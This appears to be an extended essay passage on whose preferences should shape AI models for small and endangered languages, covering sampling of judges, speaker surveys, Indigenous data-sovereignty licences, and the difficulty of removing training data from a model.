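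Diaspora volunteers could include Avars in the Kvareli district of eastern Georgia, a community that Gigitashvili surveyed between 2019 and 2024 (*The linguistic dynamics of Abkhaz, Batsbi, Udi, Avar and Chechen in Georgia*, 2026). Other Avars live in Turkey, where their ancestors settled after the Russian conquest. Some volunteers may not read Cyrillic. Diaspora Avars can probably speak more freely about Russian politics than people in Makhachkala can, but they know less about life there.

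Crowdworkers are the cheapest and quickest to find, but they are also the most likely to judge an answer by translating it into Russian in their heads or pasting it into Google Translate. The developer is then paying for a judgement of the translation instead of the original answer.

The mix of groups can reverse the result. Suppose 90% of the teachers choose A, compared with 30% of the Andi-speaking villagers, 50% of the diaspora and 70% of the crowdworkers. With 125 judgements from each group, A wins with 60%. With 350 from the villagers and 50 from each of the other groups, A loses with 42%. The developer could publish either dataset as "500 judgements in Avar".

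Asking about advice and wording separately, as the Basque website did, would help because a villager who picks B may like the words but dislike the idea of involving a relative. With a budget of only 500, the developer should probably spend most of it in several villages and towns where people speak Avar at home, play the answers aloud, and pay a few teachers to check the spelling afterwards. Andi speakers should get their own questions, starting with whether they want a model to address them in Avar, Andi or Russian. If the developer can afford only teachers, it should say that the model follows the preferences of teachers of literary Avar.

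### When the state is a claimant

Governments have a better claim to be heard than the third view tends to suggest. They pay for schools and dictionaries, and a common standard lets people from distant villages read the same newspaper. Most of the text a model can learn from is also written in that standard. But a government's interest in a language can differ from that of its speakers.

Choosing an alphabet can mean siding with a state. Tsakhur, a small East Caucasian language, has had an official Cyrillic alphabet in Dagestan since 1990 and a Latin one in Azerbaijan since 1996. The circassianworld page *New The Northwest Caucasian Languages reference page* recounts that Abkhaz went through a Latin script and a Georgian-based one, imposed in 1938, before returning to Cyrillic after Stalin's death. Since 2002, Russian law has required Cyrillic for the state languages of Russia's republics.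 A developer that offers Circassian only in Cyrillic sides with Russian law against many activists abroad, even if it considers the choice technical.

OC Media's *'A quiet, creeping Russification'* reports that school-leaving exams have been held only in Russian since 2009, that a 2018 law made classes in regional languages voluntary, and that new curricula in 2025 halved the hours for "native language". Activists whom OC Media interviewed call these measures a deliberate attempt to eradicate the languages. Dmitry Dubrovsky, who studies Russia's nationalities policy at Charles University in Prague, doubts that the aim is to destroy the languages and calls the process gradual Russification.

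The 2018 law suggests that individual choice may not protect small languages. The sociolinguist Vlada Baranova told OC Media that an active group of parents had demanded the law, and that it looks like a very liberal idea on paper because each family decides for itself. But a school can't run a class for every choice, so if enough parents opt out, the families who still want the class lose it. An AI company that adds up individual preferences could produce the same outcome. If most Avar speakers prefer answers in Russian, the company has less reason to support Avar for the people who depend on it.

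Some communities also lack an official body that could speak for them. Ataev and colleagues point out that Dagestan has never passed a law on its languages, and suggest that a majority of a language's speakers should decide whether to adopt an alphabet. The same rule would be reasonable for consent to a model, but someone would first have to determine who the speakers are.

The most serious problem is the danger to people who judge model answers. Dubrovsky warns that parents who insist on teaching national languages may face inspections by prosecutors, who could treat their demands as nationalism. This is one scholar's warning and gives no count of cases. But preference data on politics or religion records people's opinions, so choosing the better of two answers about the war in Ukraine, or about how strictly a Muslim should live, could be riskier than asking for a language class.

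Judges could still be identified after their names are removed. In a village of 195 people, sorting people by sex and four age groups leaves about 24 in each category, and adding "schoolteacher" may leave one. Fear would also distort the data. If judges pick the answer that would look safest to an official, the reward model learns to score that answer higher, and the developer then presents the state's view to other speakers as that of their own community.

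Developers should therefore not put such questions to judges in places where people can be punished for their answers. They can ask the diaspora the same questions, but they shouldn't present the answers as the views of people in Dagestan. They also shouldn't use the official position in place of the missing answers. On disputed political questions, a model could describe the main views and indicate which are risky to express, without claiming that speakers have endorsed any of them.

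### Recording the village, and what it costs

Documentary linguists deal with variation by noting who is speaking, where that person comes from, and which variety is recorded. The Rutul dataset, for example, is labelled as Kina data. Multidagestan's *What is Dagestan* describes a survey of multilingualism in clusters of two to four neighbouring villages, with results reported separately for each cluster. A developer can likewise label each judgement with the judge's village and home language instead of just "Avar".

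The main reason to keep each village's records separate is that anyone can merge them later, but nobody can undo the merge. If linguists decide next year that two varieties of Dargwa are different languages, a dataset with village labels will still be usable.

Dividing a fixed number of judgements among more varieties makes each variety's result less precise, though. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a result near 50% when a developer divides 500 judgements among different numbers of varieties. The last column uses the earlier assumption that two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.5.

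| Varieties kept separate | Judgements for each | Margin, one judgement per person | Margin, ten judgements per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | ±4 points | ±10 points |
| 5 | 100 | ±10 points | ±23 points |
| 10 | 50 | ±14 points | ±33 points |

With ten varieties and five judges in each, the developer would learn almost nothing about any single variety. Statisticians have a partial remedy, which is to combine a village's own result with the overall one:

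$$\text{estimate} = w\,p_{\text{village}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{all}}, \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}$$

Here p is the share of judgements that favour answer A, τ is how much a village's share typically differs from the overall share, and v is the squared standard error of the village's share. Suppose 30% of a village's 50 judgements favour A, compared with 60% overall, and τ is 15 percentage points. If the judgements come from five people, w is 0.45 and the estimate is about 47%. If they come from 50 people, w is 0.82 and the estimate is about 35%.

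This method makes the best use of little data, but it pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, so a village with five judges looks more typical than it is. The developer should publish the village's own figure beside the adjusted one, unless the village is so small that this would expose the people who took part. A label precise enough to protect a variety can also identify a speaker. In that case, the developer should keep the exact village private and publish only the cluster it belongs to.

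Some of the cost of collecting judgements separately for each village may be unnecessary. Ataev and colleagues cite a proposal by the linguist M. E. Alekseev for shared writing systems with dialect variants in the same primer. A model could similarly use one set of judgements about advice for several villages and adjust only the wording for each. That would work if speakers of different varieties want the same advice, but nobody knows whether they do.

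### How to find out

An experiment could test this in Avar and Andi. The developer would write 20 pairs of answers to everyday questions, avoiding politics and religion, and have speakers record them. Four groups would judge the pairs: people from Avar-speaking villages, people from Andi-speaking villages, Avars in Makhachkala, and Avars in Georgia. Half of the Andi speakers, chosen at random, would hear the answers in Avar and the other half in Andi, to show whether any difference came from the language or from the people. Everyone would judge the advice and the wording separately, which would take an hour at three minutes a pair.

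To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 45% on a given pair, the developer would need about 170 people in each group, and twice that for Andi because of the two versions. Andi has enough speakers for that, but 170 people would be more than a quarter of all Hinuq speakers.

Finally, each person would say whose judgements they would accept for a model that speaks to their family. If the groups agreed about the advice and differed only on wording, developers could share judgements between varieties and spend their money on vocabulary. If the groups disagreed about the advice more than neighbours in the same village do, an "Avar" reward model would impose some people's preferences on others. If most Andi speakers said they would accept Avar judges, or most said they would not, the developer would have better evidence about who belongs than any census has given.

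## Do speakers want models that use their language?

A developer should find out whether an Andi speaker wants a model to use Andi at all before asking whose judgements she would accept. Several research teams have asked speakers of small languages similar questions, though most of those speakers were online and already interested.

### What activists and teachers said

Mager and colleagues questioned 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including Quechua, Nahua, Mixe and Zapotec. The questions were about machine translation, not chatbots. A strong majority thought it would benefit their language, for example in hospitals, government offices and schools. Seventeen of the 22 said their community placed no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders. They wanted community members to take part in the research, but only one said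 a team would need official permission.

Fifteen people chose everyday talk from a list of subjects that a translator might usefully cover. Medicine and health, science and education, and culture and traditions each got 14 votes. When asked which subjects to keep out, people most often said none. The next most common answer was religion, by which some meant their own ceremonies and healers' songs and others meant Western religion. One person explained that ritual words have great force when spoken, so nobody should say them out of context. The objection to Western religion is awkward for developers because the Bible is the longest text available in many small languages. A few people listed law, politics or medicine. Medicine appears on both lists, perhaps because it can mean either a hospital form or a healer's knowledge of plants.

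Their worries were mostly about quality, but some feared that a translator would impose one standard on many varieties, or that people would use it instead of learning the language. They split 12 to 10 on whether researchers should release a poor system that speakers could help to correct. Mager and colleagues also describe a worry about privacy, because some communities rely on outsiders not understanding their language to keep their assemblies private. Any machine translation weakens that protection, and better translation weakens it more.

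### Being understood and being answered

In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German, a regional language of northern Germany. The table shows how many thought each tool would be useful.

| Tool | If it understood dialect | If it answered in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant, such as Siri | 71% | 48% |
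| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Some people doubted that a machine would get their dialect right. Most (59%) opposed spellcheckers, and several said they didn't want software to replace their local forms with an arbitrary standard.

Later research gives them some support. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 dialect speakers rated Bavarian text written by an AI model. They were rather negative about three of the answers. People from Upper Bavaria, where the researcher comes from, gave higher ratings than people from Lower Bavaria.

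Speakers may also want an assistant to use their dialect differently from the way they do. *DialectLLM* (2026) showed speakers of six varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Scottish, two versions of a reply in their dialect, one written as a user might write and the other as an assistant might. They preferred the assistant's version 81% of the time and the user's version 4% of the time. A chatbot trained to imitate speakers' text messages could therefore get every dialect word right and still write replies they dislike.

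Speakers' preferences also depend on the setting. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a chatbot should use African American English. Participants tended to want mainstream English in formal settings, were more open to African American English in casual ones, and liked having the option to switch. African American English is not endangered, but its speakers, like those of many endangered languages, have faced discrimination for using it.

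Nearly everyone in these surveys also speaks a standard language, so a reply in that language inconveniences them little. Low German speakers, whose language is declining, were keener on chatbots that answer in it than other German and Austrian respondents were. The grandmother who speaks only Bodo needs to ask questions and get answers in Bodo. For people who only want a model to understand their language, the useful preference data would pair a question in the small language with answers in the larger one. That fits Bird's proposal to concentrate on contact languages, provided the model can interpret the question.

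### What people ask for and what they use

The largest of these surveys took place in Indonesia, which has more than 700 regional languages. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) analysed 811 responses from speakers of 70 of them. People rated how important six tools were for their regional language. A tool scores 0 if everyone in a group called it "not important", 0.67 if everyone called it "important", and 1 if everyone called it "very important". The translation scores are slightly different because they are based on how many uses each person ticked. The columns group people by how secure their language is. A moribund language is one that only older people still speak.

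| Tool | Everyone (811) | Stable (566) | Threatened (196) | Moribund (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Translation | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Grammar checker | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Text to speech | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speech to text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Digital assistant | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Digital assistants came last overall, but their score of 0.66 still means that people on average thought them important. Those who had never used one gave lower scores, so interest might grow with experience. Speakers of threatened languages were keener than average on every tool, whereas speakers of moribund languages were less keen on everything except search. The moribund group had only 17 people, and if five of them had each rated assistants one step higher, the group's score would have matched the overall one. These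 results are therefore weak evidence that people lose interest once a language is nearly gone.

People's stated preferences for a chatbot can differ from how they use it. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba chat with a chatbot for five minutes about university and five minutes about local food and culture. The students most often speak Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba), a creole language, with family and friends, and they could write in any language. English was the main language in both conversations, though the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 15% in the one about university to 24% in the one about food and culture.

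The chatbot opened both conversations in English, which may have influenced the students, and the food conversation always came second. The students may also have expected English to work better. Bush and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided languages they didn't think a system could handle. One student who wrote in Papiamentu got a reply in Spanish and told the chatbot, in English, to speak Papiamentu. A company that looked only at its usage records could conclude that hardly anyone wanted Papiamentu, although it is the main home language of 79% of people in Curaçao.

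### Who was never asked

Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 creole speakers and talked to experts for *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*. Opinions on creole-language tools ranged from a plain yes to asking why anyone would waste time on them. Interest depended largely on how well a community knew the local prestige language, usually English, French or Portuguese. Haitian Creole speakers wanted a lot of technology, since few Haitians speak French. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin, nearly all fluent in English, struggled to think of a use for Pidgin tools and instead wanted navigation software that understood their accent and pronounced local street names properly.

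The survey was available only in English and French, so Haitians who spoke only Creole could not take part, though they had the most to gain. The other surveys have similar gaps.

| Survey | How the researchers found people | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mager and colleagues | Project websites, social media, people they knew | Ordinary speakers; anyone offline |
| Blaschke and colleagues | Word of mouth, mailing lists, heritage societies | People indifferent to dialect or technology |
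| Lent and colleagues | Twitter and Reddit | People without English or French |
| Al Kautsar and colleagues | Professional networks, teachers, journalists, language groups | People offline; people without a university education (about one in six respondents) |
| Sandoval and colleagues | A website for paid survey participants | People who don't use such sites |
| Bush and colleagues | University seminars | Everyone who isn't a student |

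More responses of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose an online survey reaches the sort of people who make up 30% of a language's speakers, and 80% of them want a chatbot. If nobody knows what the other 70% think, support among all speakers could be anywhere from

$$0.3 \times 0.8 = 24\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 = 94\%$$

When Blaschke and colleagues excluded the 115 respondents who were involved in preserving their dialect, the others ranked the tools in nearly the same order, which suggests that activists did not skew the ranking much. But the remaining respondents had also chosen to fill in a questionnaire about dialect, so they may care more about it than other speakers do.

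### The father in Kenya

Linguists were arguing about whose wishes count long before chatbots existed. In 1992, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged wrote *Another View of Endangered Languages* in reply to several colleagues who had called on the profession to resist language loss. He described a speaker of Dahalo, a small language of Kenya, whose teenage sons understood it but spoke only Swahili. The father was proud that they had been to school and did not seem to regret the change. "Who am I to say that he was wrong?" Ladefoged asked. Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in a Scottish fishing community, answered in 1993 that parents often abandon a language because other people despise its speakers, and that their grandchildren, who no longer face that contempt, may wish they had learned it.

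Ladefoged is surely right that an outsider should not tell this man how to talk to his sons. But the man's pride is weaker evidence of what he would have chosen if the school had also taught in Dahalo. Gabriel's point that people adapt to deprivation by wanting less applies here. Dorian's reply still doesn't give a linguist the right to overrule the father. Descendants can regret almost anything their parents did, including staying in the village, and the public is more likely to hear from those who regret losing a language than from those who never think about it.

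The two positions conflict less over AI than over child-rearing because decisions about AI are easier to reverse. A community that declines a chatbot today can build one later if it has good recordings, but nobody can record a speaker who has died. That descendants may regret the loss is therefore a good reason to offer speakers a chance to record their language now, but a much weaker reason to train a model. The Dahalo father could have raised his sons in Swahili and still agreed to recordings. If he had refused, his descendants would have permanently lost something, but the decision about recording his own voice would still have been his.

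Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, is the kind of descendant Dorian had in mind. According to WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts*, he grew up knowing only a few words of Owens Valley Paiute. He then found an archive with a dictionary and recordings of elders, including his great-great-great-grandfather, and began learning the language from it.

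Present speakers can leave something similar for alignment by recording how they think people should act, and why. An elder could explain, for example, how a sister should deal with a brother who wants to sell the family's field. That explanation could be useful to the elder's great-grandchildren whatever machines they have. Developers usually collect people's choices between two chatbot answers instead, and the answer she preferred in 2026 will mean little to her great-grandchildren.

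### Members who no longer speak it

Before Coleman learned Paiute, he could not have judged a sentence in it, and the tools he later built are for people in that position. Excluding them from decisions about a teaching tool would be strange, but so would letting them outvote speakers on grammar. If a people has 2,000 members, 40 of them fluent speakers, and each member has one vote, the speakers hold 2% of the votes.

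It makes more sense to ask fluent speakers and learners different questions. Fluent speakers should decide whether an answer is correct. Learners can say whether an explanation helped them, and they have a good claim to a say in whether a teaching tool gets built. FOSTERLANG (2026), a European research project, designed a survey on Gaelic, Scots and Shaetlan (the speech of Shetland) that asks about AI tools and is open to people who aren't fluent. The results will be most useful if the researchers report fluent and non-fluent people's responses separately.

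### When bad text is most of the text

When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, he found that people who didn't know the language had written nearly all of it. Many had pasted in machine translations, and one article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles, but more machine-made text arrived. In 2025 he asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed. The journalist Jacob Judah reported these events that year in *MIT Technology Review*.

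Bad articles do more harm in a small language because there is less good text to outweigh them. Scannell points out in *Minority Language Wikipedias in an AI-Dominated World* that developers routinely train multilingual models on Wikipedia. He estimates that people have written fewer than a billion words of Irish ever, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. In a language with a million words online, adding 500 machine-written articles of 400 words each would make them a sixth of the new total, while the same number of articles in English would make no difference to a model's English.

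Learners are also at risk, and a fluent chatbot could mislead them more than the fake vocabulary books do, because it answers every question. The Endangered Languages Project advises anyone planning a chatbot to ask who wanted it and who will be responsible if it teaches a child to say something offensive to her grandparents.

Mager's 22 respondents were thus split over a trade-off. A poor system may improve if speakers can correct it, but its mistakes can spread before anyone corrects them, and that work falls on the few people able to do it.

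### Tools that members built

Coleman's Paiute archive was far too small to train a language model, so he and his colleagues combined an existing model with hand-written rules. The model breaks an English sentence into simple parts, and the rules assemble the Paiute translation from a known vocabulary and grammar. WHYY reports that the system doesn't invent a translation when it doesn't have one. It can translate only what its rules cover and is still at an early stage, but Coleman's online dictionary is already available.

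Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, taught its own people to label 30 years of recordings and built a speech recogniser that its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says is 92% accurate. Jones once gave a popular translation tool a Māori sentence about men and women holding on to the land, and it returned an English sentence about a white man and a white woman keeping the land.

Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe inventor, avoids generated speech altogether. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, describes her Skobots, small robots that answer a spoken question by playing recordings of Indigenous volunteers. In *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages*, Mills (2026) reports on a 12-year-old in Michigan who is building a robot with Boyer's help to learn his language, Anishinaabemowin.

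These tools do less than a general chatbot, but someone in the community can check what they produce. The evidence that community members value them comes mainly from the tools' builders and from journalists, and none of it includes user ratings. There is better evidence that people want control of the work. Loyola Marymount University describes a workshop that Coleman held in June 2026 for more than 60 invited guests. One guest, Kiana Maillet of the Lone Pine Paiute-Shoshone Tribe, said that outsiders should supply technology, training and support and then let the community lead.

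### A translator, a teacher and an adviser

"Do you want AI in your language?" is too broad a question. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Gap Analysis and Stakeholder Insights Report* (2026) separates three uses for Irish: a spoken chatbot for public services, a conversational assistant for people of all abilities, and spoken teaching tools. Its priorities come from consulting organisations rather than surveying speakers, but the distinction is sound, and it matters for alignment because the same answer can be good in one tool and bad in another.

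| Tool | What judges compare | Who should judge | An error to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Two translations of one sentence | People fluent in both languages | A changed meaning, as in the Māori example |
| Teaching aid | Two corrections of a learner's sentence | Speakers for accuracy; teachers and learners for usefulness | An invented word that the learner will repeat |
| General assistant | Two answers to a question about life | Speakers of different ages, sexes and villages | Advice that could cost someone her family's support |

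Suppose the woman in Assam writes her brother an angry message in Bodo. A translator should keep the anger, even if every judge thinks she ought to be more polite, while an adviser might reasonably suggest that she wait a day. If a learner asks how to say "the field is mine", an assistant should give her the sentence, but a teaching aid might first ask her to try. A developer who pooled judgements from these different uses would train a translator that softens messages and a teaching aid that gives learners the answer before they try.

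Wanting a model to translate also doesn't imply consent to being advised by it. Mager's respondents welcomed machine translation, but it would be wrong to cite them as evidence that Indigenous communities want a chatbot to tell them how to settle a quarrel.

### Asking people who have tried one

A better survey would recruit people from a list of households instead of through a post on social media, and interviewers would ask the questions aloud in the small language or the contact language. For each tool, people would say whether they wanted it to understand their language, reply in it, both or neither. They could also answer that the tool would be harmful, an option that Blaschke and colleagues regretted leaving out.

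The researchers would then lend people a working version for a month. It would open each conversation in a language chosen at random, so that an English greeting didn't bias the result. The researchers would record which language each person used but not what they said, and ask the same questions again at the end. If the model worked equally well in both languages, people who still chose the contact language would be doing so because they preferred it, not because the model was worse in the small one.

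Part of Dorian's argument is testable too. Researchers could survey a random sample of adults whose grandparents spoke a language that their parents didn't pass on, including people who have moved away and take no part in reviving it. The survey would ask whether they regret the loss, and whether they would rather have recordings, lessons or a chatbot. If many regret the loss but few want a chatbot, that would be a reason to use the remaining elders' time for making recordings instead of comparing answers.

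## Can a community keep control of its data once a model is trained?

A community that records its elders while it still can has the kind of material AI companies are short of. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to expand the data available in neglected languages. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that the coalition hopes to reach more than 3 billion people within five years and is still working out its governance. On the third view, each community should decide whether to hand its recordings over. But if its authority ends when training starts, the community has no say after that first decision.

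Communities that want more than this usually speak of data sovereignty, a people's claim to govern the collection, use and sharing of data about or from them. The instruments meant to secure it differ mostly in whether anyone could enforce them against a company.

### Principles without a court

In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A university could satisfy FAIR by carefully labeling a people's stories and putting them online for anyone to download. It would still breach CARE if it never asked that people, or if companies profited from the stories and the people got nothing.

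Under CARE, the right to control data belongs to Indigenous peoples as groups. No court enforces it, though a funder can refuse money to a project that ignores it. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers control of oral traditions and literatures, but Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024), in New Zealand, points out that the declaration also creates no direct means of enforcement.

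OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) is older and more specific. A committee in charge of a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada drew it up in 1998, at first without possession. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP*, a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, and access means the community can get its data wherever it is kept. Possession is physical control, which the Centre calls "the mechanism by which ownership can be asserted and protected".

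A company that trained a model on a First Nation's recordings without its agreement would breach OCAP, and so would a university that kept the only copy and wouldn't let the community use it. The Centre says no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, so First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up research review committees and signed data-sharing agreements. These bind a visiting researcher much more easily than a company that already has the recordings. The Centre also registered OCAP as a trademark after researchers misrepresented it. The trademark should help it stop false claims of compliance, but not the use of anyone's data.

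Some Māori organisations are taking physical control of their data. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a storage network that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operating arm of a tribal leaders' group on data, is setting up independently of government systems. Such a network can keep a company from getting a copy of the data, but it can't retrieve a copy the company already has.

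### Guardians of Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that built the Māori speech recogniser, treats itself as the guardian of its recordings rather than their owner. Its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, 2022), explains the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, any benefit from the data must flow back to the people it came from. Te Hiku doesn't release Māori data openly, and it decides access requests according to Māori custom.

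The licences also cover tools. Kukutai (2024) notes that the licence for Te Hiku's programming interface forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech). Te Hiku Media's terms for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, also forbid using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without such terms, a company could get around a licence on the recordings by training on the output of a model that learned from them.

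A company might breach Te Hiku's licence by running a thousand hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and training its own recogniser on the transcripts. Te Hiku, acting for the people whose speech it holds, could then close the company's account or sue for breach of contract. No court seems to have tested the licence yet, and Te Hiku calls it a work in progress.

Te Hiku has accepted similar terms as a user of other people's recordings. In 2024, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, opened its archive for the first time to develop AI tools. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions, which Ngā Taonga, the recordings' caretaker, set after consulting Māori. Te Hiku may not make money from the access or reuse the recordings beyond what the parties agreed, and it gets only material that has already been broadcast and carries no restrictions. The last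 condition, a review of whether the tools handle dialect better afterwards, is unusual because it applies to the trained model as well as the data.

Te Hiku had already held back one of its own models because of how it handled a dialect. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the speech recogniser's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and its word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. One new version had a lower error rate than its predecessor but misspelled such words, which earlier versions had spelled correctly. It turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

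The team suspected that the 930 hours of English speech it had added were causing the problem. It held the model back until it had fixed this using about 90 hours of recordings with plenty of regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. A company that looked only at the average would probably have released the faulty version. Te Hiku could refuse to release it because it had the recordings, the engineers and the final say over release, all of which it would have had without the licence.

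### A licence with two sets of terms

Two African legal scholars, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) with colleagues for African datasets. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains how it works. Everyone who uses the data must credit its source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income have few other obligations. Users in richer countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing power, training or a share in the work. The licence doesn't forbid commercial use.

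So far, one dataset uses the licence. It is a collection of speech in Dholuo, which has about 5 million speakers in Kenya. The people who helped make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. The provider holds the rights and is supposed to consult the community about the benefit, but the licence doesn't require this, so it is still unclear who represents Dholuo speakers.

If an American company trained on the Dholuo recordings without offering anything, the provider would have to notice, prove it, and probably sue in another country. Tarkowski questions whether anyone can enforce the benefit clause. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report, and Mozilla projects supported the licence, so his doubts carry some weight. He also notes that Chinese AI companies owe nothing, because the licence counts China as a developing country. Esethu, a variant from the research lab Lelapa AI, separates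 Africa from everywhere else. Chinese companies would therefore owe something under Esethu, but it also puts Bolivia in the same category as the United States.

### Collectives, commons and refusals

A data collective bargains for many contributors. The blog commentary *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?* describes recordings of 39 at-risk languages in Pakistan. The communities share the recordings free with researchers and non-commercial users, but companies have to negotiate for them, as Meta did. The contributors hold their rights through whoever bargains for them, and a company that used the free research copy in a product would be in breach. Enforcement is more promising than under a public licence, because the company has signed a contract with someone who can sue.

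UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, are promoting a related idea, data commons. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines these as frameworks through which communities decide together how others may use their data, with the benefits coming back to them. The incubator offers mentoring and six months of workshops, then teams present proposals to possible funders. Applications closed on 14 August 2026. The application form, Open Data Policy Lab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, states that the partners will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities. It is too early for results, and even if everything goes well, the immediate product will be better funding proposals. The scheme does not help communities whose data a company has already taken.

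The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a grassroots network of African researchers, has had to deal with refusals to share language data. Its leader, Chenai Chair, told the AI Now Institute (2026) about communities where younger people wanted to collect their language as a link to their families, but their elders said "absolutely not". Chair thinks such refusals should be clearly recorded and the work should not go ahead. But Chair says this leaves "a vacuum of governance", because other people will still push to digitise the language. Chair doesn't claim to have an answer and gives no figures for how many communities refused or how often outsiders respected their decision, so the hub's experience is more useful as a guide to asking permission than as evidence that refusing prevents digitisation.

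*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a critical review in the journal *AI and Society*, compares projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. It finds both good practice and serious ethical failings, and concludes that real community control is vital in every region, though the details have to vary. Who could hold the right to control the data also differs between languages. Irish has a state whose agencies can sign contracts. In Paraguay, most Guaraní speakers are not Indigenous, so a licence that gave the right to Indigenous communities would exclude most speakers, while one that gave every speaker a vote would leave those communities outnumbered. Inuktitut is spoken in Canada, where OCAP began, but the Centre says the principles are specifically for First Nations. Māori have tribal broadcasters with decades of recordings, which few other peoples can match.

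### What a licence can't reach

All these instruments work best on data that nobody outside the community has yet. The head of Mozilla Data Collective, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on text scraped from the internet. The founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI told the news site Context that some large datasets contain Indigenous data "with unexplained origins". A community can't enforce a licence against a company if it can't find out where the company got the data. It may not hold the copyright either, because in older collections this often belongs to the linguist or missionary society that made the recordings.

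Other material is free to use because somebody chose an open licence. Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit and share any adaptation under the same terms. Lawyers still disagree about whether those terms apply to a model trained on the text. An archive that published stories under this licence can take down its own copy, but it can't withdraw permission from people who already have copies and comply with the licence.

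Okorie found in workshops that many people who worked on African language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. She also says that funders typically require CC0, a tool for giving up nearly all rights. Creative Commons, which publishes these licences, has taken the criticism seriously, and asks in *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) how openness must change to remain just.

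### Taking a judgement back out

An archivist can delete the file that holds a recording. But training spreads the effect of each example across a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and mixes it with the effects of all the other examples.

A reward model with a single pair of answers shows why the developer can't simply subtract one judge's contribution. Let g be the lead of answer A over answer B. Each time a judge picks A, training raises the lead by

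$$\Delta g = \eta\,(1-P)$$

where P is the probability that the model already gave to that choice and η is the step size, here 1. The lead starts at zero, so P is 0.5 and the first judge's choice raises it to 0.5. When a second judge also picks A, the model already gives that choice a probability of 0.62, so the lead rises by only 0.38, to 0.88. Now the first judge withdraws. If the developer subtracts her 0.5, a lead of 0.38 is left. But a model that had never seen her choice would have a lead of 0.5, because the second judge's choice would have counted for more. In a real model, with billions of parameters and a very long series of steps, nobody can work out such corrections exactly.

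The only certain way to remove a community's data from a trained model is to go back to a version from before the data was added and train again without it. Machine unlearning methods take less computation. They adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but they are less reliable because a little further training can sometimes bring the material back.

| | Recording in an archive | Judgement used in training |
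|---|---|---|
| What the holder must find | One file, usually with the speaker's name | One row, usually without a name |
| What deletion leaves behind | Copies that people have downloaded | The effect on the model, and any released copies of it |
| What complete withdrawal takes | Getting those copies back | Retraining, and getting released models back |
| How the speaker can check | Ask for the file | Hardly at all, since one judgement changes little |
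| Harm if it stays | Strangers can recognise her voice and hear her story | Slight, unless many judges withdraw together |

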